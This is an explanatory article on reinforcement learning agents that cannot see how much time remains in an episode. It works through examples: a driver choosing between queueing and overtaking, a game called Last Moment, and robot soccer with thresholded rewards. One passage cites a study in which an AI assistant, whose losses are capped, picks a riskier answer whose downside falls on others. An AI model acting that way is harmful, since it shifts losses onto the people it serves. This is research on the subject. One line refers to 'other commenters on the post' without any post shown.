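# Misplaced risk and inaction in reinforcement learning agents that cannot see the deadline

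## What a time limit is and what the agent is told about it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Developers usually train an agent over many separate attempts, called episodes. Some episodes end because of an event in the task, such as a robot falling over or a player winning. Many others end only because they reach the time limit, or deadline, a fixed number of steps after which the software stops the episode and begins a new one. An ending caused only by the time limit is called a timeout.

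The agent often gets no information about the counter. Its input may include positions, speeds and distances, but nothing that would let it work out how many steps remain. Such an agent is time-unaware, while a time-aware agent has the remaining time in its input.

An agent that can see how much time remains may take risks in the last few steps before a deadline, or do nothing once it has no goal left to reach. The task can reward both behaviors, so they are often not faults, even though they look like faults. An agent that cannot see the time remaining cannot time either behavior, so it spreads risk or inaction over the whole episode. It takes chances while there is still time to be patient, or stays careful after caution no longer helps. It may set off for goals it cannot reach, or stand still from start to finish.

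The main experiments on the subject come from *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018), a conference paper from Imperial College London. The team trained agents with and without the remaining time in their input, on small purpose-built problems and on 19 simulated control tasks. Optimal control theory had long treated the remaining time as essential to problems with a deadline, and Harada had made the same case for reinforcement learning in 1997. But Pardo and colleagues judged that researchers in the field and the designers of its popular benchmarks had largely overlooked this idea.

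### A driver and a bell

One of those small problems, Queue of Cars, is a good running example. A driver sits in stop-and-go traffic, nine slots from an exit. At each step, the driver can stay in the queue or overtake. Staying moves the car forward one slot with a probability of 50% and never causes an accident. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80%, but has a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the drive, and a 10% chance of leaving the car where it is. The only reward is 1, for reaching the exit. Suppose that a bell rings after 20 steps and the exit closes.

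The driver stands for the agent, and queueing and overtaking are its actions. The state is the situation in which it acts, described fully enough to settle what can happen next and how likely it is. The reward is the number that comes back after each action. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. With a time limit of T steps, the return from step t onward is

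G(t) = R(t+1) + γ·R(t+2) + γ²·R(t+3) + … + γ^(T−t−1)·R(T)

Here R(t+1) is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. A driver who reaches the exit on the twelfth step has a return, measured from the start, of 1 if γ is 1 and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99. The sum stops at R(T), so it leaves out anything that would have happened after the time limit.

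In their early survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) give three interpretations of the discount factor γ: an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an endless sum finite. A task with a fixed number of steps doesn't need the trick, because its sum is already finite, but many developers still keep γ slightly below 1 to favour early rewards. The discount factor carries no information about how much time is left. At γ = 0.99, a reward's weight halves with about every 69 steps of delay, and this rate is the same whether the deadline is ten steps away or a thousand.

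A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state is the expected return from there onward under a given policy. A fixed policy depends only on what is visible and not on the time left. It may randomise, as in "in the fifth slot, overtake three times in ten". A time-dependent policy may choose differently in the same slot when the time left differs. Time-dependent policies are the starting point in theory for tasks with a deadline. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define both the policy and the value separately for each step of the episode. They note that one rule for all steps is typically enough when there is no limit and the environment does not change over time. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that, with h steps left, takes the action that is best for h steps, then the one that is best for h−1, and so on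 down to the last. When the rules of the task are known, backward induction finds these actions by solving the last step first and working back to the start.

They are usually unknown, so the agent has to estimate values from experience. Monte Carlo methods wait until an episode, such as a drive, has ended. They then add up the rewards that followed each state and move that state's estimated value towards this total, called the return.

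Bootstrapping methods update the value of a state one step after leaving it, using the reward received plus the discounted current estimate for the next state. If the car moves up to a slot with a high estimate, the estimate for the slot it left rises at once, well before the car reaches the exit. At a true end there is no next state, so the method counts future reward as zero. Much of the trouble with hidden deadlines starts here, because a timeout makes future reward zero in a state where, on most other visits, it was not.

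### Why the remaining time is part of the state

A description of a situation is a state in the strict sense only if it includes everything about the past that affects the future. This is called the Markov property. When the bell actually ends the drive, the car's slot is not a state in this sense because it doesn't include how much time is left.

Two drivers are each one slot short of the exit, one with a single step left and the other with twenty. Both stay in the queue, and it does not move. Although their slot, action and traffic were the same, the first driver's drive ends with a return of 0, while the second has nineteen more tries.

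The right action also depends on the time left. On the last step, overtaking has a 0.8 probability of reaching the exit and queueing has 0.5, so the driver should overtake. With twenty steps left, a driver who stays in the queue misses the exit only if the queue fails to move on all twenty steps, which happens about once in a million drives. Overtaking straight away would carry a one-in-ten chance of a collision for almost no benefit.

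Pardo and colleagues suggest thinking of such a task as a stack of T copies of the same environment, one for each time step, with a last level at the bottom where the episode ends. Every action takes the car down one level, whether or not the car also moves forward. Nine slots and twenty steps make at most 180 combinations of slot and time step, but an agent that sees only the slot receives just nine different inputs. Situations that call for different actions therefore look identical to the agent, which is called state aliasing.

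Aliasing restricts what the agent can do, because a fixed policy must choose the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, in all situations the agent can't tell apart. It also distorts what the agent learns. To a time-unaware agent, the timeout looks random, and how often it seems to happen in a given place depends on the agent's policy. An agent that stays in its starting place for the whole episode times out there once every T steps, which looks like a risk of 1/T per step. If it always leaves immediately, it never times out there, and the apparent risk is zero. The same place can therefore seem safer or more dangerous as the policy changes during training, even though the task stays the same.

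If the time limit never varies, telling the agent how many steps it has taken gives it the same information as telling it how many remain, and an agent with a memory could count the steps itself. Pardo and colleagues supplied the remaining time because that also works when the limit changes from one episode to the next.

### Deadlines that belong to the task and deadlines that only serve training

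All of this assumes that the time limit is part of the task, as the final whistle is part of a football match. A goal after the whistle does not count, so a team that is one goal down with a minute to play is right to send everyone forward.

Many time limits are a convenience for training rather than part of the task. Developers who want a robot to walk indefinitely may still reset it every 1,000 steps, because fresh starts expose it to a wider variety of situations than one long walk would. The task itself does not end at step 1,000, so the return that matters includes rewards beyond that step.

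A termination is an end that belongs to the task itself, such as reaching the exit, crashing or falling. A truncation is a stop imposed from outside, when the task could have continued. A timeout is a termination if the time limit is part of the task, as in a match that ends at the whistle, and a truncation if it isn't, as when a robot's run is stopped at its thousandth step.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a widely used software library for training environments, uses a racing car to show how the meaning of an episode's end changes what the agent should do. The car has to complete a set number of laps. If the race truly ends at the finish line, it doesn't matter if the car crosses at a speed and angle that would put it into the wall a moment later. If only the recording stops there, the agent should drive as though the race continued, collecting somewhat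 less reward within the recorded laps but finishing them more safely. The track and the car are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from the road which kind of ending the designer chose.

Kaelbling and colleagues make a similar point with a numerical example in which an agent has three possible opening moves. Over a horizon of five steps, the moves earn 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. Over an endless horizon with a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest average reward per step in the long run. Whether the agent has chosen well therefore depends on which measure it was supposed to maximise.

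Confusing the two roles causes problems either way. If the deadline is real and the input hides it, the result is the aliasing described above. If the deadline is only a convenience and the learning method treats it as a real end, the method leaves out the rewards that would have followed. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a bias in value estimation from ignoring the tail of the return. The standard repair is partial-episode bootstrapping, which keeps using the estimate for the next state at a timeout, as if the episode had continued. Showing such an agent the clock without this repair would teach it to exploit the deadline, for example with last-second gambles that are wrong once the robot is in use and the deadline no longer exists.

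### Why an agent with no taste for risk can look like a gambler

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. It ignores how widely the outcomes spread around that average, which is why, as *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026) notes, such methods are often called "risk-neutral". Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning includes a measure of risk in the objective, but the agents in the deadline experiments are not trained this way.

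Risk-taking near a deadline therefore means choosing an action with a larger chance of irreversible failure only because it raises the expected return. The driver who overtakes on the last step instead of queueing raises the collision risk from 0 to 10% and the expected return from 0.5 to 0.8. A collision forfeits only later rewards, and there are none after the last step. Earlier in the drive, the same collision would forfeit a good chance of reaching the exit.

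A time limit can also make idleness the best choice. Suppose each attempt to move now burns a little fuel, which counts as a small negative reward, and the car is five slots from the exit with two steps left. It cannot arrive in time, so any further driving lowers the return, and the best action is to switch off the engine.

The driver's last-step gamble may not be acceptable to the people in the oncoming lane. In Queue of Cars, a collision and a missed exit both score zero, so an agent that maximises this reward will treat them as equally bad. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) work out a general version of this problem in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. Their agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. The process stops if the budget reaches zero, and somebody else bears any losses beyond that point.

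One of their examples is an AI assistant whose user has 10 points of goodwill left, with one answer still to give. A moderate answer gains 10 points with a probability of 90% and loses 20 otherwise, an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 points with a probability of 95% and loses 100 otherwise, an average gain of 4.5. The moderate answer is better for anyone who bears the full loss. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has. With losses capped at 10 points, the averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer. They call its objective "ostensibly risk neutral" because nobody specified any appetite for risk.

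Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, with a small enough budget and close enough to the end, a reward-maximising agent chooses the action with the best upside, however bad the downside. They call this risk-seeking, and note that this differs from the usual meaning in game theory, which concerns the shape of an agent's utility function. A long horizon has the opposite effect, because an agent with many steps ahead has much to lose if it is stopped. In one of their numerical examples, the best policy includes the risky action at a horizon of 100 steps but not at 200. These policies are calculated for agents that plan with the exact horizon, which is why the agents can switch at the right moment.

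## Work out the best behaviour as the deadline nears

If the developer knows the rules of the task, including all the probabilities, they can use backward induction to work out exactly when the agent should change its behaviour. They start with the last step, where the best action in each situation is easy to find because nothing later can matter. This tells them what each situation is worth with one step left, which is all they need to find the best action with two steps left, and so on.

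*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) applies this reasoning to the shot clock, which limits how long a team can hold the ball before shooting. With one second left, the team must take any shot it can, because a poor shot is better than none. With two seconds left, it can be a little more selective, because it can turn down a bad shot and still attempt one at the last second. The team should therefore accept worse shots as time runs out, even though the players and the basket are the same.

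Backward induction produces a time-dependent policy. According to *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019), it always finds an optimal deterministic policy for a given number of steps. But that policy can depend heavily on the number of steps, and in general no single policy is optimal for every number.

### Queue of Cars, solved from the last step

Let V(d, n) be the driver's chance of reaching the exit from d slots away with n steps left, if every choice from then on is the best one. This chance is also the expected return, because only arrival earns a reward and Pardo and colleagues set γ to 1 in this task. V(0, n) is 1 because the driver has arrived, and V(d, 0) is 0 for every d above 0 because the bell has rung.

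With n steps left, the two actions are worth

queue: 0.5 · V(d−1, n−1) + 0.5 · V(d, n−1)

overtake: 0.8 · V(d−1, n−1) + 0.1 · V(d, n−1)

The probabilities in the second line add up to 0.9 because the other 0.1 is the probability of a collision, which has a value of 0. V(d, n) is the larger of the two results.

Compared with queueing, overtaking adds 0.3 to the probability of moving up a slot and takes 0.4 from the probability of being in the same slot a step later. Queueing is therefore better exactly when 0.4 · V(d, n−1) is greater than 0.3 · V(d−1, n−1), or

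V(d, n−1) / V(d−1, n−1) > 3/4

The ratio is the driver's prospects after a step without progress divided by its prospects after a step forward. Waiting is better when the ratio is above three quarters. Below that, losing a step is worse than the risk of a collision.

| Slots to go | Steps left | Queue | Overtake | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | overtake |
| 1 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.880 | queue |
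| 1 | 3 | 0.950 | 0.890 | queue |
| 2 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.640 | overtake |
| 2 | 3 | 0.770 | 0.784 | overtake |
| 2 | 4 | 0.867 | 0.838 | queue |

Pardo and colleagues give the rules of the game but not these values or the other figures for this task below, which follow from the rules by direct calculation.

When the driver is one slot from the exit, gambling is the best choice only on the last step. When the driver is two slots away, gambling is best with two or three steps left, and queuing is best with four or more.

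The best behaviour can be to take a risk and then return to caution, even as the deadline gets closer. Suppose the car is two slots away with three steps left, and the driver overtakes successfully. The car is now one slot away with two steps left, so the driver should go back to queueing. If the attempt instead fails without a collision, the car is still two slots away with two steps left, and the driver should try again.

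*On Risk and Time Pressure* (2021) models a person who can spend limited time either thinking about a problem or attempting it. If the deadline is far enough away, the best plan can start with risky attempts, move on to thinking and end with a "Hail Mary period" of further attempts.

Further back in the queue, whether to overtake depends on how many spare steps the driver has, which is the number of steps left minus the slots to go. Overtaking is right with at most one spare step when there are two to four slots to go, at most two when there are five to seven, and at most three when there are eight or nine. A driver who starts nine slots away with 20 steps should therefore begin by queueing. Overtaking from the starting slot becomes right only if the car has not moved in the first eight steps, which happens about once in 256 drives.

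A driver who follows this policy reaches the exit in about 87% of drives, compared with about 75% for one who never overtakes and about 35% for one who always overtakes.

When at least 13 steps remain, queueing is best in every slot, so the driver could ignore the clock until only 12 steps remain. In tasks whose rules do not change over time, the best policy commonly depends on the time left only near the end. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to a problem in physics, describes the same two phases.

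Switching at slightly the wrong time often reduces the agent's chance of arriving only a little. When the agent is two slots from the exit with three steps left, queueing instead of overtaking lowers that chance by only 1.4 percentage points. But queueing one slot from the exit on the last step lowers it by 30 points, and overtaking from that slot with twenty steps left lowers it by about 10. A trained agent that switches one step early is therefore less worrying than one that never switches or one that gambles throughout.

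### What moves the switching point

The threshold of 3/4 comes from the probabilities in this game. If the risky action raises the chance of advancing by g and has a chance c of disaster, caution is better when the ratio is greater than g/(g + c). Here g is 0.3 and c is 0.1, which gives 0.3/0.4, or 3/4. If the collision risk were 20% and the chance of advancing stayed at 80%, the threshold would fall to 0.6, and the driver would queue in more situations.

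With no steps to spare, however, the collision risk no longer affects the decision. A single step without progress would put the exit out of reach, so a driver who fails to advance loses everything with or without a collision. The ratio is therefore zero, and overtaking is right whatever c is, as long as it improves the chance of moving forward.

That conclusion holds only because a collision scores no lower than a missed exit. Suppose the developer subtracts k points for a collision. On the last step, one slot away, overtaking is then worth 0.8 − 0.1k and queueing is worth 0.5, so queueing is better once k is greater than 3. A developer who finds last-second overtaking unacceptable can therefore prevent it by changing the reward, without hiding the clock from the agent.

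The discount factor also affects the choice, but it is a poor substitute for knowing the time left, because lowering it makes the driver more impatient even when the deadline is far away. At γ = 0.9, a driver one slot from the exit should overtake with two steps left as well as with one. If γ is below about 0.86, the driver should overtake from that slot however much time remains, because even a short delay makes the reward too small to justify waiting.

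### When inaction is best

If there are more slots to go than steps left, queueing and overtaking both have an expected return of zero, as does any mixture of them. The agent can overtake into oncoming traffic on every remaining step without lowering its expected return, so erratic behaviour at this point does not show that it has learned badly.

Once the exit is out of reach, any penalty for moving, even a millionth of a point, makes staying still better than moving. A driver who pays for fuel should therefore switch off the engine at that point. Every move also carries a penalty in Pardo and colleagues' gridworld, so the best policy there is to stay in place when no goal is close enough to reach in time.

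A higher fuel penalty can make inaction the best choice even when the goal is still reachable. A driver nine slots from the exit with nine steps left has to advance on every step, which happens in about 13% of drives even if the driver overtakes every time. The driver should therefore give up after the first failure, which gives an average of about 4.3 attempts. If the penalty per attempt is more than roughly 0.031 points, the expected fuel penalty outweighs the chance of arriving, and the driver should never set off. One slot from the exit with one step left, the same penalty would be small compared with an 80% chance of success.

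To tell whether an idle agent is making a mistake, a developer needs to weigh what the agent loses by acting against the chance that enough time remains for the action to succeed.

### When only winning, drawing or losing counts

In Queue of Cars, having less time left at the same slot can make the driver switch from caution to risk, but never from risk to caution while the exit is within reach. In a match, the effect of the remaining time also depends on the score.

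Colin McMillen and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University came to this problem through robot soccer. Their team used hand-written rules for a 2005 competition. *Thresholded-Rewards Reinforcement Learning* (McMillen, 2006) gives the example of a rule to play very aggressively when losing with one minute left. *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) replaced such rules with a calculation for a simplified match, in which the team picks one of three plays at each step and the opponents never change their strategy.

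| Play | Team scores | Opponents score | No goal | Average change in goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | 25% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | 97% | −0.01 |

McMillen and Veloso rewarded only the final result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. If the aim were instead the best average goal difference, the team should choose the balanced play at every step, since the other two plays reduce that difference on average.

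The state now has to include the score as well as the time left. If W(x, n) is the value of a lead of x goals with n steps left, with a negative x for a deficit, then

W(x, n) = the largest, over the three plays, of P(score) · W(x+1, n−1) + P(no goal) · W(x, n−1) + P(concede) · W(x−1, n−1)

W(x, 0) is 1, 0 or −1. In the last step, a team one goal behind has a value of −0.75 with the offensive play, −0.95 with the balanced play and −0.99 with the defensive play. Conceding again does not lower its value, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. A team one goal ahead has a value of 0.98 with the defensive play, 0.95 with the balanced play and 0.50 with the offensive play. If the score is level, the balanced play is best, with a value of 0.

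With two steps left and the score level, the balanced play is already worth slightly more than 0. A goal for the team leads to a position worth 0.98, while a goal against it leads to one worth −0.75. Each has a probability of 5%, so the value is 0.0115. Both sides are equally likely to score, but the team gains because it can then protect a lead or take risks to recover from a deficit, while its opponents carry on as before.

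These small gains add up over a match of 120 steps. A team that always plays the balanced strategy wins 44.2% of matches, loses 44.2% and draws 11.6%. McMillen and Veloso calculated that the optimal policy wins about 50%, loses about 35% and draws about 15%, for a value of 0.1457. The optimal team attacks when it is well behind, defends when it is well ahead and otherwise plays the balanced strategy. As time runs out, it switches at smaller leads and deficits.

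The leading team therefore becomes more cautious as the deadline approaches. Anyone who expects every well-trained agent to take more risks near the end would mistake this caution for a fault.

In some positions, the choice of play also no longer matters. Each step can bring at most one goal, so the result is settled once the score difference exceeds the number of steps left. A team that is two goals behind with one step to go will lose whatever it does. If the score difference equals the number of steps left, the team that is behind can still draw, so its choice still matters.

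McMillen and Veloso state this condition backwards. They write that the number of steps remaining is greater than the score difference, which would include a goalless match with all 120 steps left. Their diagram correctly places the regions at large score differences with little time left. In the doctoral thesis *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, McMillen (2009) repeats the error for the soccer example but, for a different game, correctly explains that neither team has time to score enough points to change the result.

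Research on foraging animals has found a similar pattern. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes experiments in which yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a steady amount of food and one with a variable amount but the same average. The birds preferred the variable feeder when they were short of energy and the steady one when they had plenty. A later version of the theory adds that the preference should disappear when energy is very low or very high, much as the choice of play stops mattering at extreme scores.

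### How much a team can gain by watching the clock

McMillen and Veloso repeated the comparison on 5,000 randomly generated tasks, in case their first example was unusually favourable. For each play, they drew the opponents' chance of scoring per step at random from 0 to 50% and set the team's own chance at 90% to 100% of that figure. The team was therefore the weaker side whichever play it chose. When it maximised the expected goal difference, its average value was −0.0659, meaning that it lost 6.6 percentage points more often than it won. When it took account of the time and the score, the average rose to 0.1971.

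The improvement is large, although an average margin of 20 points hardly justifies the claim that the team wins "with high probability". The improvement also depends on opponents who do not adapt to the score. If they too attacked when behind and defended when ahead, the team would lose some of its advantage.

*Can a Weaker Player Win?* (2026) shows something related mathematically. A player with two styles of play who is weaker in both can sometimes have a positive expected result over a limited number of rounds by adapting their style to the score.

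A weaker team may need to take risks well before it falls behind. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, argues that such a team should accept a lower average score in exchange for a wider spread of results. If it plays for the best average, it will usually finish close to that average and lose.

An ice hockey team that is behind can gamble by replacing its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. According to Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations*, Asness and Brown found that this nearly quadruples the opponents' chance of scoring but less than doubles the team's own. They still recommend it with 5 minutes 40 seconds left for a team one goal down, and with 11 minutes 40 seconds left for a team two down, though coaches wait much longer. As in robot soccer, a larger deficit makes the gamble right earlier.

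McMillen's thesis tested the approach in a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of five. Each game lasted 2,000 steps, and the team using it played 3,000 games against each of six fixed opponents. Against one of them, which kept two attackers, one midfielder and two defenders throughout, it won 1,185 games and lost 946. Yet judged by average score alone, it would have seemed the worse team, because it scored 1.24 points per game and conceded 1.53. It tended to win narrowly, because it defended its leads, and to lose heavily, because it attacked when it was behind.

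The advantage in that match-up was 0.080, below the 0.131 that the calculation had predicted. McMillen attributes such gaps to the time players need to move into new positions, which the model left out. When switching is slow, a late change of strategy therefore helps less than backward induction predicts, unless the developer includes the delay in the model.

Whether an agent should play cautiously when ahead also depends on the reward. McMillen tried a version in which all losses were equally bad but the reward for a win was proportional to its margin. Under this reward, the best policy never turned defensive and kept playing to increase the margin, even when the win was certain. A developer needs to check that the reward makes a lead worth protecting before deciding that an agent should have protected it.

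### Planning only the end

The number of states in McMillen and Veloso's calculation grows with the square of the number of steps, because a longer match has more time levels and more possible scores. They therefore looked for shortcuts and tested them on 60 of the random tasks. Exact planning over all 120 steps gave an average value of 0.1699. A simpler agent ignored the clock and the score for the first 40 steps, maximising the expected goal difference, and planned exactly for the last 80. It achieved 0.1612, about 95% of the full value, with fewer than half as many states.

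Saving effort evenly across the match worked less well. An agent that planned for the whole match but could change its play only every 15 steps achieved 0.0957.

In *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, Kane and Simmons (2012) avoid the larger set of states by preparing several policies in advance, each with a different degree of risk. They estimate the full range of rewards each policy brings from every state. As it acts, the agent repeatedly switches to the policy most likely to take its total above the target, choosing riskier policies when the target is hard to reach and safer ones when it is easy. This makes larger tasks manageable, but the agent can choose only from the prepared policies, so it may miss the best action.

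The success of planning only the last 80 steps fits another of McMillen's calculations for the soccer example. For each of the 120 steps, he took the optimal policy and replaced its choice at that step alone with the balanced play. The change barely hurt performance near the start of the match, but hurt it far more near the end.

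## Predict what an agent does when it cannot tell how much time is left

An agent that cannot see the time left cannot follow the switching rules that backward induction produces, however long it trains. It can learn at most the best fixed policy, a compromise between all the moments that look the same to it. According to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the best fixed policy can be worth significantly less than the best time-dependent one when episodes have a limited length.

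A developer who works out this compromise can predict much of what a well-trained time-unaware agent will do and which of its mistakes further training will not remove.

### One slot from the exit with three steps left

Suppose the driver in Queue of Cars starts one slot from the exit, three steps before the bell. A driver that can see the clock queues on the first two steps and overtakes only on the last, which it needs in a quarter of drives. It collides in 2.5% of drives, runs out of time in another 2.5% and, as calculated above, arrives in the remaining 95%.

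A driver without a clock has to overtake with the same probability, q, on all three steps. On any one step, the driver reaches the exit with probability s and stays in its slot with probability k, where

s = 0.5 + 0.3q

k = 0.5 − 0.4q

The rest, 0.1q, is the probability of a collision. The driver gets a second step only if it is still in the slot after the first, and a third only if it is still there after two, so

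chance of arriving = s(1 + k + k²)

chance of a collision = 0.1q(1 + k + k²)

| Driver | Arrives | Collides | Runs out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clock, always queues | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| No clock, overtakes half the time | 90.35% | 6.95% | 2.7% |
| No clock, always overtakes | 88.8% | 11.1% | 0.1% |
| Sees the clock | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The best q is almost exactly one half. Tossing a coin on every step beats always queueing and always overtaking, but it falls 4.65 percentage points short of the driver with a clock.

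Nearly all of that shortfall comes from collisions. The coin-tossing driver runs out of time about as often as the driver with a clock, but it collides almost three times as often. Of its 6.95 points of collision risk, 6.5 arise in the first two steps, when the driver with a clock never overtakes. On the last step it is too cautious. It still queues half the time, so its chance of reaching the exit is 65% instead of 80%.

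The time limit determines which option the compromise favors. The next table repeats the calculation for a driver who starts in the same slot with one to five steps.

| Steps before the bell | Best fixed chance of overtaking | Arrives, no clock | Arrives, with clock | Collides, no clock | Collides, with clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 11.0% | 5.0% |
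| 3 | about 50% | 90.4% | 95.0% | 7.0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | about 5% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 96.9% | 98.8% | 0% | 0.6% |

Being unable to see the time makes an agent reckless under one time limit and overcautious under another. With a limit of two steps, the driver without a clock should always overtake, and it collides more than twice as often as it would with a clock. With a limit of five steps, it should never overtake. It then has no collisions, but it runs out of time in 3.1% of drives, compared with 0.6% for the driver with a clock.

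In the full game, the car can reach the last slot early or late in the drive. The driver has only one rule for that slot, so the rule has to suit every arrival time, weighted by how often each occurs.

### When the best fixed policy is to do nothing

In Queue of Cars, the compromise still gets the driver to the exit most of the time. In Last Moment, another small problem from Pardo and colleagues, an agent without a clock has nothing to gain. The agent starts in state A. On each step it can stay there for no reward, or jump to state B and receive a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps, and later rewards count in full.

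An agent that jumps earns 1, then loses 1 on each step after the jump. A jump on the last step therefore returns 1, while a jump with two steps left returns 0, with three left −1, and with ten left −8. A time-aware agent waits for T − 1 steps and jumps on the last one.

A time-unaware agent has to jump with the same probability p on every step it spends in A. If there are only two steps, it earns 1 if it stays on the first step and jumps on the second, and otherwise earns 0. The probability of earning 1 is p(1 − p), so the best choice is p = 0.5, which gives an expected return of 0.25.

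With three steps, the possible jumps return −1, 0 and 1. The expected return is

−p + p(1 − p)² = −p²(2 − p)

which is negative for every p above zero. An agent that jumps half the time loses 0.375 on average, and one that jumps immediately loses 1. The best fixed policy is to stay in A for the whole episode and earn nothing.

The same holds for every longer time limit. An agent that jumps with a constant probability at each step is more likely to jump early than late, because it can only jump late if it hasn't jumped already. Early jumps also have lower returns. With three steps, the possible returns average zero, so giving more weight to the early ones makes the expected return negative. With more than three steps, the average is negative even before this weighting.

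In a 2017 workshop version of their paper, Pardo and colleagues wrote that staying put was the best a time-unaware agent could do for any time limit longer than one step. For two steps, this is true only if the agent cannot randomise, and even then jumping at once does equally well. They corrected this in a later version, which gives the best policy as jumping 50% of the time when the limit is two steps and never jumping when it is longer.

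A large enough reward can make the agent jump. If the jump earns a reward of r, the best fixed policy includes jumping only when r is greater than (T − 1)/2, the average penalty over all the steps on which the jump might happen. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the reward would have to exceed 499.5, whereas a time-aware agent would jump on the last step for any positive reward.

An agent that stands still for 1,000 steps in this task may have discovered the reward and correctly learned that, without knowing the time, trying to collect it loses more than it gains on average. Such an agent looks like one that never discovered the reward, but more exploration would only confirm what it has learned.

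Lowering the discount factor γ would get the agent to jump, but at the wrong time. Postponing the jump by one step lowers the reward's discounted value by 1 − γ and avoids a penalty worth γ. If γ is below one half, the loss exceeds the gain, and the agent should jump on the first step, even if it can see the clock. Measured without discounting, it would then lose T − 2 points per episode.

### What the trained drivers learned

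These calculations describe the best possible fixed policies, and a trained agent may do worse. Pardo and colleagues trained drivers for Queue of Cars with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes a policy in small steps, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. PPO learns a probability for each action, so it can represent a coin toss. Training lasted a million steps, and the supplement to the workshop version gives the time limit as 15 steps in both training and evaluation.

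The time-aware driver learned to adapt its overtaking to its distance from the exit and the time left. The workshop version also shows five time-unaware drivers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Each settled on a different mixture of queueing and overtaking across the nine slots, and none could respond to the time. In the paper's words, such agents "cannot possibly gauge the necessity to rush".

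The benefit of seeing the clock can be calculated from the game's rules. With nine slots and 15 steps, the driver can spend up to six steps without progress and still reach the exit. The best time-dependent policy starts by queueing, and overtakes from the first slot only if the car has not moved in three steps. It reaches the exit in about 60% of drives, compared with about 30% for always queueing and 35% for always overtaking. A driver without a clock that uses the same mixture in every slot does best by overtaking about 45% of the time, and then reaches the exit in about 45% of drives. Seeing the clock therefore raises the success rate by about 15 percentage points, over three times the gain in the three-step example.

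The rules may also explain why the seeds led to such different drivers. The slots are interchangeable for a driver without a clock, because it only has to advance nine times without a collision and waste at most six steps, no matter where. Swapping its rules for any two slots therefore leaves its chance of arriving unchanged. For example, a driver that always overtakes in five slots and always queues in the other four arrives in about 43% of drives, whichever five it picks. There are 126 ways to pick them, and all are within two percentage points of the best uniform mixture. Since these policies perform about equally well, small accidents early in training could decide which one the agent learns.

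A developer who trains only one such agent could see it overtake in the third slot and queue in the fourth, and look for the cause in the traffic, when the only cause may be the random seed.

### Chance as a substitute for a clock

Randomising helps an agent only when different situations look the same to it, so an agent that can see everything relevant, including the time, never needs to randomise. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that for an agent without memory, the best randomised policy can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin.

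Their example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, B earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while A brings an equal penalty and leaves the agent in place. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent that always picks A earns at most one reward, then stays in the state where A is penalized on every step. An agent that chooses by coin toss averages zero per step.

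With rewards and penalties of 1, an endless task and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart has a return of 10. The coin-tossing agent has an expected return of 0, and the best deterministic agent without memory has a return of −8. The gaps between these returns grow in proportion to the rewards and penalties, so they have no upper limit. Singh and colleagues rejected the general hope that learning methods degrade gracefully when the input hides part of the state, because confusing just two states can cause a loss of any size.

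The example has no deadline, but knowing how much time has passed would solve most of the problem. An agent that alternates between A and B earns a reward on every step except possibly the first, for a return of at least 8, without ever finding out which state it is in. It only needs to know whether the step is odd or even, and Singh and colleagues point out that this requires a memory of elapsed time.

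A more recent theoretical paper, *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026), covers partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a large class of tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. In these tasks, if policies can depend on the time step but have no other memory, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomised one. Randomising thus makes up for a missing clock, and an agent that has a clock does not need to randomise, even if other information remains hidden.

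Other commenters on the post compared the example to the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory about a motorist who should take the second exit but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. The two-step version of Last Moment has much the same structure. The agent should act at the second step but cannot tell it from the first, so it does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to act.

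Randomizing is a poor substitute for seeing the clock, though. In Last Moment, it recovers a quarter of the benefit of seeing the clock with two steps and none with three. In the three-step drive, it raises the arrival rate from 88.8% to 90.35%, while seeing the clock would raise it to 95%.

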